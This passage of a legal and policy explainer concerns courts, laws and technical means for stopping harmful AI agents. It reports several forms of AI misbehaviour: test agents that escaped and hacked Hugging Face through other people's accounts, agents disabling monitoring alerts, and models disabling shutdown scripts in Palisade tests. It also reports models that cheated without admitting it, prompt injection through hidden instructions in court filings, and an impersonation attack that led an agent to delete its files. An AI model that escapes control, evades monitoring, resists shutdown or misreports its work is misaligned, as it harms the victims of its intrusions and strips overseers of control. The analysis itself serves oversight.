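At a Senate hearing that month, the law professor Paul Ohm said that if the published reports had "OpenAI employee" in place of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that the comparison doesn't settle the matter because the CFAA, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, punishes intentional access. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the current law.

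Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI and privacy, disagreed. He argued that after several such incidents, a company can no longer claim that it didn't know what its agents could do. This is a good argument that OpenAI was careless, or will be if there is another incident. It is a weaker argument for a hacking charge, because knowing that agents might break in somewhere is different from knowing that they are doing so. Even the CFAA's provision on reckless damage requires the access itself to be intentional.

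#### Two lawsuits that ask for an order

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in a California state court on September 29. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorization. LASST is not asking for damages. Because Hugging Face is not a party, LASST has to show an injury of its own, and it claims it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of injury in 2023, in a case brought by a doctors' association, as long as the spending was not for the lawsuit itself.

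LASST relies on the California hacking statute that Amazon invoked unsuccessfully against Perplexity. OpenAI would find it harder to use Perplexity's defense, because no customer had asked the agents to do anything, and they were running on OpenAI's systems for OpenAI's own test. LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But a company can still raise other defenses, including that the harm was not foreseeable, and the hacking statute covers only those who act "knowingly".

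The order LASST wants would also be hard to enforce. It would mostly forbid what is already illegal, and OpenAI never meant its agents to break in. California state courts generally punish contempt only when someone willfully disobeys, so another accidental escape might go unpunished. An order to take specific precautions, such as physically separating test machines from the internet and letting an outside inspector check them, would work better because OpenAI would have to choose whether to comply.

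California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a claim that depends more on danger to the public than on intent. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI answered that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

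Bonta also points to OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. An order that only required OpenAI to monitor its agents might therefore achieve very little. An effective order would have to require controls that the agents cannot access, and someone other than OpenAI would have to test those controls.

### What Hugging Face could have done in four days

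If Hugging Face had gone to federal court on the Thursday it disclosed the intrusion, the court would have had perhaps two working days before OpenAI made the connection on Monday.

| Step | Time it usually takes | What it would have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Letter asking hosts to keep their logs | Same day | Evidence saved, if the hosts agreed |
| Police letter requiring the same | Same day, once police take up the case | Evidence saved for 90 days |
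| Lawsuit against unnamed defendants | A day or two to prepare and file | A case in which to ask for orders |
| Emergency order for hosts to act on | One day for Coreflood, five for Glupteba | Accounts used in the attack cut off |
| Permission for early subpoenas | Days to a few weeks | Authority to demand hosts' records |
| A host's answer to a subpoena | Often two weeks or more | Name and address of the account holder |

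Not knowing the defendants' names would have been a small obstacle, since Microsoft and Google have sued unnamed botnet operators for years. In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25*, Google asked under seal for an emergency order against the people behind BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. Google also used "Does 1–25" for a group that ran a phishing kit called Lighthouse. At a November 2025 hearing, Google's lawyer said the company had already taken down two servers and 2,100 of about 2,500 domains (Inner City Press, 2025). Hugging Face could have described its defendants as whoever ran the agents that entered its systems on particular dates.

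But OpenAI already knew about the attack and had not recognized itself as the attacker. If a judge had issued an order on Friday telling the unknown operators to stop, OpenAI's lawyers could have read it that evening and, in good faith, done nothing. The agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until July 19, when the company began to stop the tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

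An order to a cloud firm would have blocked the agents' route without stopping the agents. OpenAI later found that its models had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, one as a relay and another to store data. Closing those accounts would also have shut out the third parties who owned them. A report to a host's abuse team is often quicker than a court order and can have the same effect. Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion, so a judge would have asked what harm remained to prevent. The best answer was that nobody knew whether the attacker would return.

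#### Tracing the agents by subpoena

Federal rules generally forbid demands for evidence until the two sides have met to plan the case. They can't meet when one side is unknown, so the plaintiff has to ask the judge for early subpoenas. A host then has up to 14 days to object, and many hosts notify the customer first.

In this case the first customer identified would probably have been another victim. Hugging Face would then have needed the records of who had connected to that person's account, and another subpoena to the owner of the internet address in those records. If each stage took three weeks, three stages would take nine, and some hosts would have erased their logs by then. Writing to the hosts on the first day to ask them to keep their logs was therefore probably the most useful legal step available, though a private letter, unlike one from the police, does not normally oblige a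 firm outside the case to keep anything.

Hugging Face could also have asked AI companies to search their logs for a sample of the attacker's commands. It had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and only a few companies had models capable of such an attack. No law requires a company to do this for another company, and the search would have found nothing if the attacker had used a private copy of an open-weight model, or if OpenAI had searched only its customers' accounts and not its internal tests. Still, OpenAI had been in touch since the first day, so an exchange of samples might have identified the operator before the weekend.

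#### An emergency power over hosts

Perez proposes giving officials emergency authority to order agents stopped at the infrastructure layer, meaning the servers and networks they run on. American law gives nobody that power, although a member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Perez reviewed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

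Such a power would save the time needed to prepare a lawsuit, as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did, but an official would still need to know which servers to name. Perez's proposal to give supervisors an enforceable right to see companies' evidence would have helped more in July, because the evidence that identified the agents was in OpenAI's records.

### The order barring a phishing group from Gemini

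A court can also try to take an AI model away from the people misusing it. On June 12, 2026, Google filed suit in Manhattan against the makers of a phishing kit called Outsider. The kit imitated hundreds of trusted websites and included step-by-step instructions for building more imitations with Google's Gemini and similar AI tools, according to Brittain in *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit*. Google had found more than 1.5 million web addresses linked to the kit between November and April. Criminals could rent it for as little as $88 a week, according to Swift (2026) in *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products*.

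That same month, within two weeks of Google's suit, a federal judge barred the group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams (Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*). The group is based in China and organizes over the messaging app Telegram, so the judge had little hope of jailing anyone who disobeyed.

In practice Google has to carry out the ban. It can look for accounts that share a phone number, payment card or internet address with known members, or that send prompts resembling the kit's instructions, then close them and refuse new ones. Google could do this under its own terms of service without a court order. The order is more useful outside Google, since other AI companies and web hosts can act on it. Any that knowingly helped the group afterwards might be in contempt.

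A scammer whose account Google closes can open another with a new phone number or switch to an open-weight model. As well as using the order, Google worked with the FBI and with AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, which were to block the texts before they arrived, according to Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*. Blocking texts is probably more effective, because it works no matter how a scammer wrote them. Schneier (2026), in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, was not sure the lawsuit would have any effect.

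#### Locking one person's account

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions about her. OpenAI had already suspended his account. About a week later, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

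This order was much easier to enforce than the one against Outsider because it told the company that controlled the account to leave it off, and everyone knew whose account it was. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes Kahn's order as covering the user's "accounts", which is better than naming a single login, but the company would still have to recognize the man if he signed up under another name. A court dealing with a harmful agent could use the same kind of order once it knew which customer ran the agent and which model provider served it.

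### Agents that pay for their own servers

Even the deployed agents that have their own money still depend on an operator to some extent.

The best-known early example was Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey put on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and it later promoted a cryptocurrency that made its holdings worth more than a million dollars. Ayrey ran the program and controlled its wallet, so a plaintiff could have served him.

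In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and Flashbots, the firm whose relay filtered Tornado Cash transactions, tried to give up that kind of control over an agent. They gave it an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and sealed the password and key in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. For a set period neither company could log in as the agent or spend its money.

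Paying bills automatically has also become easier. In 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced x402, which lets a website quote a price to a program and receive a stablecoin payment before answering its request. In February 2026 a startup called Conway Research published software for an agent that pays for its own server and AI model from a crypto wallet and shuts down when the money runs out.

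Somebody still launched the agent and can usually be found through the first payment into its wallet. A hosting firm can switch off its server even if the wallet's key is sealed inside, although the money would then be stuck. If the agent rents a commercial model, the provider can close its account. If it holds USDC, Circle can freeze the tokens, leaving the agent unable to pay for more computing. A freezing order addressed to the token issuer may therefore be the simplest way to stop a self-funded agent whose location nobody knows.

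A court order would be hard to enforce against an agent that runs an open-weight model, pays in ether or bitcoin and keeps copies on hosts in several countries. The court would need to find every copy and issue an order that each host would obey. The person who launched the agent might be no more able to stop it than Tornado Cash's developers were to stop their pools. No court appears to have dealt with such an agent yet. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data center, in which case there would also be no hosting firm for a court to order.

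### Identifiers and registration

Identifiers are supposed to let anyone who encounters an agent find out who is responsible for it. The user-agent string at issue in the Perplexity case is too easy to fake for that. A newer method, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures. An operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key, which its agent uses to sign each request. The website checks the signature against the public key, so nobody without the private key can imitate the agent.

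A valid signature shows which key signed the request, but someone still has to connect the key to a person. Blycha and colleagues argue more generally that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry in which every agent belongs to at least one identified legal person, along with machine-readable rules that software checks before the agent acts. The responsible person or an authority could revoke the agent's permission to act, and organizations would admit only registered agents. A plaintiff could look up an agent to find out whom to serve.

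#### Cost

LASST counted about 1,200 agents communicating with one another in OpenAI's test. A company can start that many in minutes and delete them the same day, so registering each one would be pointless. Registering the operator once and having all its agents sign with its key would be far cheaper. Drone registration in the United States already works similarly. It costs five dollars for three years, and hobbyists can put one registration number on all their drones.

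The larger burden would fall on websites, which would have to check signatures and decide how to treat visitors without them. Big sites might also admit only agents from companies they recognize, which could shut out small developers. Registration could then protect the largest AI companies from competition without making anyone easier to sue.

#### Privacy

If an identifier revealed a person's name, every site could record what that person's agent read and bought. A reporter who used an agent to study a company would reveal the investigation by visiting its website. Agents could follow the model used for drones here too. Drones broadcast an identifier that anyone nearby can receive, but generally only the aviation authority and the police can match it to the owner. A private victim would then need a court order to learn the name, which brings back some of the delay. That delay seems acceptable,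 since one subpoena to a registry is still much quicker than following an agent through several hosts.

#### Evasion

Registries accumulate false names unless someone checks them. Coreflood's operators had given false postal addresses, and criminals still register domain names under invented identities. Stricter checks would lead some of them to steal registered users' identities, much as OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside their framework as one of its limits.

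Registration would almost certainly not have helped in July. OpenAI had no reason to register agents that it believed could not reach the internet, and agents that were entering systems with other people's credentials would have been very unlikely to present their own. Registration would be much more useful in a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity, where a known company runs an agent openly and the site wants to know when the agent visits.

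A narrower duty would fit the July case better. It could require companies that test agents capable of hacking to keep searchable records of everything their test machines send outside, and to answer within a day when a victim asks whether an attack came from them. This would take some storage and staff time, but users would not have to identify themselves. It would work only if the companies were honest and their agents could not alter the records, and it would not help against a criminal running a private copy of an open-weight model.

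## Huffman v. U.S. Steel: an order addressed to the AI agent itself

On November 30, 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, addressed a footnote in her *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.* ruling to "any AI agent reading this order." She asked the agent to caution people who seek its help during a hearing or trial. She attached no penalty, so the footnote's effect depends on how developers have built the agents that read it.

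### The footnote

Darren Huffman, a former U.S. Steel employee, accused the company of disability discrimination and retaliation. *Federal Judge Bans Lawyers From Using AI to Answer Questions in Court* (Agraz, 2026) describes a November 12 hearing at which Huffman's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, kept consulting his phone before answering the judge, sometimes for 20 to 30 seconds. Applewhite first said he was writing notes into a "system" that pulled up his record, according to *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026). When Rosenstengel asked whether he was using AI, he readily said yes. She told him to argue the case himself, but he continued.

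Rosenstengel wrote that Applewhite was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court" (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). She did not sanction him but changed her courtroom rules. Lawyers and people who represent themselves may no longer use AI while presenting an argument or during a trial, but may still use it to prepare written documents.

Footnote 11 is on the last page of the 34-page ruling. According to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026), Rosenstengel asks any AI agent that can tell a user wants legal analysis during a hearing or trial to say that courts generally frown on this. The agent should also advise the user to consult the local rules, the rules of professional conduct and the judge in the case. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who posted the footnote on his blog at Reason, thought it unclear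 whether such a note would affect any AI program's behavior.

His doubt seems justified. An agent could find the ruling through a web search or in its training data, but it would have to work out that the user was in court. Applewhite told Reuters that his system worked offline and drew on ten years of legal records, so it would probably never have found the footnote. A lawyer who had ignored a judge in person would also be unlikely to follow a warning on his phone. The request could do more for people who represent themselves and don't know the rule, particularly if developers read it and add such a reminder.

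### Why penalties do not deter an agent

Rosenstengel can sanction a lawyer who breaks her new rule, but she has no similar power over a chatbot. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains the difficulty by comparing AI agents with human agents, such as employees and company directors. Penalties influence people because people care about their own interests, and AI agents arguably have no self-interest. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Jail would not work either, because an operator can start another copy of an agent in seconds.

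A developer could program an agent to value its own funds, so that a fine would matter to it. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The agent would have a reason to put its own money ahead of its user's interests.

A built-in penalty also fails if the reward for a task is large enough. Suppose a developer gives an agent *R* points for finishing a task and subtracts *F* points for ignoring a stop order. If the agent gets nothing for stopping, it will ignore the order whenever *R* is greater than *F*. However large a penalty the developer chooses, some task could be worth more. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of values can express the rule that disobeying is never acceptable, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The developer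 instead has to rank the stop command above every other goal.

Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. A customer service agent may misstate a company's refund policy because a question is unfamiliar, and a threat would not improve its answer.

### Building agents to obey the law

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, takes a different approach. It proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would help the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the article, traces the proposal to the ordinary law of agency. An employee who forges an invoice on his boss's orders can go to prison himself, so he has a reason to refuse, and this makes it harder for the boss to profit from crime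 by delegating it. The threat of prosecution doesn't deter an AI agent, so O'Keefe and his co-authors want developers to build in the refusal.

Agents would not need the rights of a legal person for this to work. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a startup founder whose market research agent copies data from websites. The agent can follow or break the sites' terms whatever its legal status, so Kolt calls such agents "de facto" subjects of law.

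An agent that reliably obeyed the law would have to obey court orders. Its developer would have to decide whether it should also respect an order's spirit, and might have to do so before the Supreme Court rules in *Apple v. Epic*. The agent would also need to work out whether the order bound its operator, and what to do if courts in two countries disagreed.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* accepts that the law could give agents duties without rights, but doubts that developers can make agents obey it reliably. In experiments, models have deceived people and broken explicit prohibitions. An agent might therefore follow the law during testing and break it when nobody is checking, which the commentary calls "performative compliance".

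*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt co-wrote, identifies problems in the law itself. Many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that does not transfer easily to software. Some conduct is also harmless when one person does it but damaging when thousands of agents do it at high speed. For example, many agents might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets.

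The proposal is most convincing for clear prohibitions, such as those on forgery or breaking into computers, where an agent rarely needs to interpret much. Court orders are harder because each one applies to particular people and can be faked.

### Forged orders

If an agent obeys any text that looks like a court order, anyone who can write such a text can control the agent. A language model receives web pages and emails as text, just as it receives its user's instructions. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in a page or document, a technique called prompt injection. Rosenstengel's footnote similarly puts instructions for AI in a document that an agent might read while working for someone else. She did it openly and is a real judge, but software cannot easily confirm either fact from the text alone.

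Litigants can use the same method. Schneier (2026) describes a legal filing that contained hidden instructions for AI. Filings are generally part of the same public record as the judge's rulings, so an agent that obeys any instruction it finds there might obey the other side's lawyer. One reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that the hidden instructions would still be in the file if a court that does not use AI today later used it to decide which documents to archive.

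Impersonation can work even without hidden text. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. One researcher changed a display name to match an agent's owner. The agent noticed the trick in its usual chat channel, but in a new private channel it accepted the impostor and followed instructions to shut down and delete its files.

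People fall for forgeries too. Volokh has documented dozens of forged court orders that people sent to Google and other companies to get web pages removed from search results. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' details to hackers who posed as police officers and sent fake emergency requests. But a suspicious employee can call the court clerk to check an order.

An agent could check whether an order is genuine by looking up the case number on the court's website. This would catch crude forgeries, but judges kept several of the most effective orders secret at first, including those against Waledac and the Oasis hacker, and the lookup could not distinguish a secret order from a fake. Courts could instead sign their orders cryptographically, as operators sign their agents' requests under Web Bot Auth. Thousands of courts would then have to manage keys securely, and a valid signature would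 still not show whether the order bound a particular agent's operator.

A sensible rule would depend on what the supposed order demands. Obeying a forged order to transfer money could cause a permanent loss, while pausing for an hour and sending the document to the operator's lawyers usually does little harm. But even pausing can be harmful, for example if a dishonest competitor sends fake orders to a shop's agents on its busiest day.

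### What developers tell their models

Developers have largely adopted the view that text an agent merely reads is not a command. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should treat instructions in documents, emails and search results as information. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives such text no authority by default. Under either set of rules, a model that found Rosenstengel's footnote would have no duty to tell a lawyer about it. It could do so because the lawyer would want to know, and that may be the most the footnote can achieve.

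Both documents also tell models to let authorized people stop them. Claude may object, but it should not lie or sabotage anything to prevent a legitimate shutdown. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue self-preservation as a goal. So in practice, a court that wants to change a model's behavior has to serve the company, whose staff can verify the order and carry it out.

Perez examined a different set of documents, in which companies describe how they will manage severe risks from their models. None commits its company to keeping models interruptible or explains how to halt a model that is already running. Anthropic's policy, for example, commits it in some circumstances to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", and OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches its highest risk level without adequate safeguards. Anthropic still switched off Fable 5 within hours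 in June, so a company can be able to shut down a model without having published a plan for doing so.

AI models do not always obey instructions to allow shutdown. In 2025 researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program, even when told to let it run. The frequency ranged from never to almost always, depending on the model and the wording of the instructions. A tendency to prioritize finishing the task probably explains much of this behavior, and clearer instructions generally made it less common.

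Perez also cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Every leading model the institute tested had tried to cheat, and none reliably admitted doing so. This is only indirect evidence about stop commands, but it matters because courts often rely on sworn statements of compliance. An operator should not swear that an agent has stopped merely because the agent reported it.

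### Laws that require a way to stop

Legislators can require people to keep the means of stopping an agent, rather than rely on it to obey. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26 will require organizations using a high-risk system to suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Like the logging duty, these requirements apply only to high-risk systems and have the later start date.

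Perez notes that the act does not let public authorities press the stop button. Authorities can order a system off the market, and the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 14 could still help a court, because a company that has to build in a way to stop its system will struggle to argue that it cannot obey an order to stop it.

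Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, sets a similar rule for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. Suppliers must include a way to end or interrupt these contracts. An immutable contract like Tornado Cash's pools would not meet this requirement, but the article does not cover the pools because they move money and do not share data under an agreement. In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting the article as part of a package to simplify digital rules. In the United States, the GENIUS Act puts a comparable duty on stablecoin issuers.

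Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on July 23, 2026, with Representative Nathaniel Moran as co-sponsor. It would require developers above a certain size, measured by revenue and computing power, to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After a defined kind of incident, the secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps. According to Perez, the bill is the first American proposal to give an official power over an AI system that is already running.

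With such a law, the government could have acted against Fable 5 without stretching export rules, and Anthropic would have known what kind of incident justified action. But the law would do little about models with published weights. California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024, reflected this limit by covering only the modified versions still under the developer's control. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

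Perez's survey covers laws, technical standards, international agreements and company policies. These are the seven instruments with binding duties or powers to stop something:

| Instrument | Who can or must stop what |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Organizations using a high-risk system must suspend it if it appears dangerous |
| Korea's informatization law | Heads of central government agencies can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people |
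| Korea's AI law | The science minister can order a company to end a violation of its safety duties |
| Vietnam's AI law | Providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and officials can require suspension |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers must stop illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat |
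| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a customer's license if the customer disables the labeling of AI content |

Only the EU law, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law cover stopping a running system. The others cover stopping a service, its content or a customer's right to use it. Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete because it assigns duties to both companies and officials.

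The proportion of seven in forty slightly understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws about companion chatbots, which mostly require disclosure and referrals to crisis services. Counting these as one entry would make the proportion seven in 28. The survey also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, some of which let officials take driverless cars off the road.

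### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The incidents in Perez's study came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified them separately, using rules that Perez had developed on 80 others. The study then dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. That left 1,213, of which 972, or about 80 percent, ended without a stop. In the other 241, something interrupted the system:

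| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Decision by the company, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| Order from a government agency | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| Automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Courts stopped the system in about 3 percent of incidents. Of their 41 orders, 28 were based on public law, such as constitutional or human rights, and 13 on private claims. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro. In 2020 an Italian court found that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders discriminated unlawfully and had to change.

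The 80 percent figure needs some care because Perez counted only interruptions of harm in progress. After a security robot ran into a child at a California shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez recorded no stop. Some harms end too quickly for anyone to intervene. The database collects cases where something went wrong, so it probably misses many systems that someone quietly stopped in time.

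In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, someone could have stopped it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. Legal authority was missing in 87 percent of the cases involving ordinary tools that only produce an output, but in only 14 percent of those involving agentic systems. The remaining agentic cases lacked the technology.

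These classifications are less certain than the basic count. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 percent of incidents, but two coders would often agree by chance because most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa, written *κ*, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Perez reports a *κ* of 0.46, which implies that the models would have agreed by chance about 63 percent of the time. They agreed in only 60 percent of cases on whether a stop had been feasible, with a *κ* of 0.32. Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed before the full set was resolved. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

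The legal share also depends on the study's choice to count harm from deepfakes and other AI-made content as a legal gap, even though it states that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand. Counting that harm as a technical problem would make the legal share considerably smaller.

There is little evidence on agents. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agentic systems, many of them cars and robots. Of those 120 incidents, 32 percent ended in a stop, a higher rate than for other tools. The means of stopping was missing in 30 of the agentic incidents, but only six of those involved software agents, too few to say much about agents that shop or write code.

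Perez found two cases of a system resisting an attempt to stop it, and both have ordinary explanations. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco, and Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to stop. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising the same political subject in unrelated answers, which its developer, xAI, blamed on an unauthorized change to its instructions. The Palisade tests are better evidence that a model can resist a stop command, although they took place in a laboratory.
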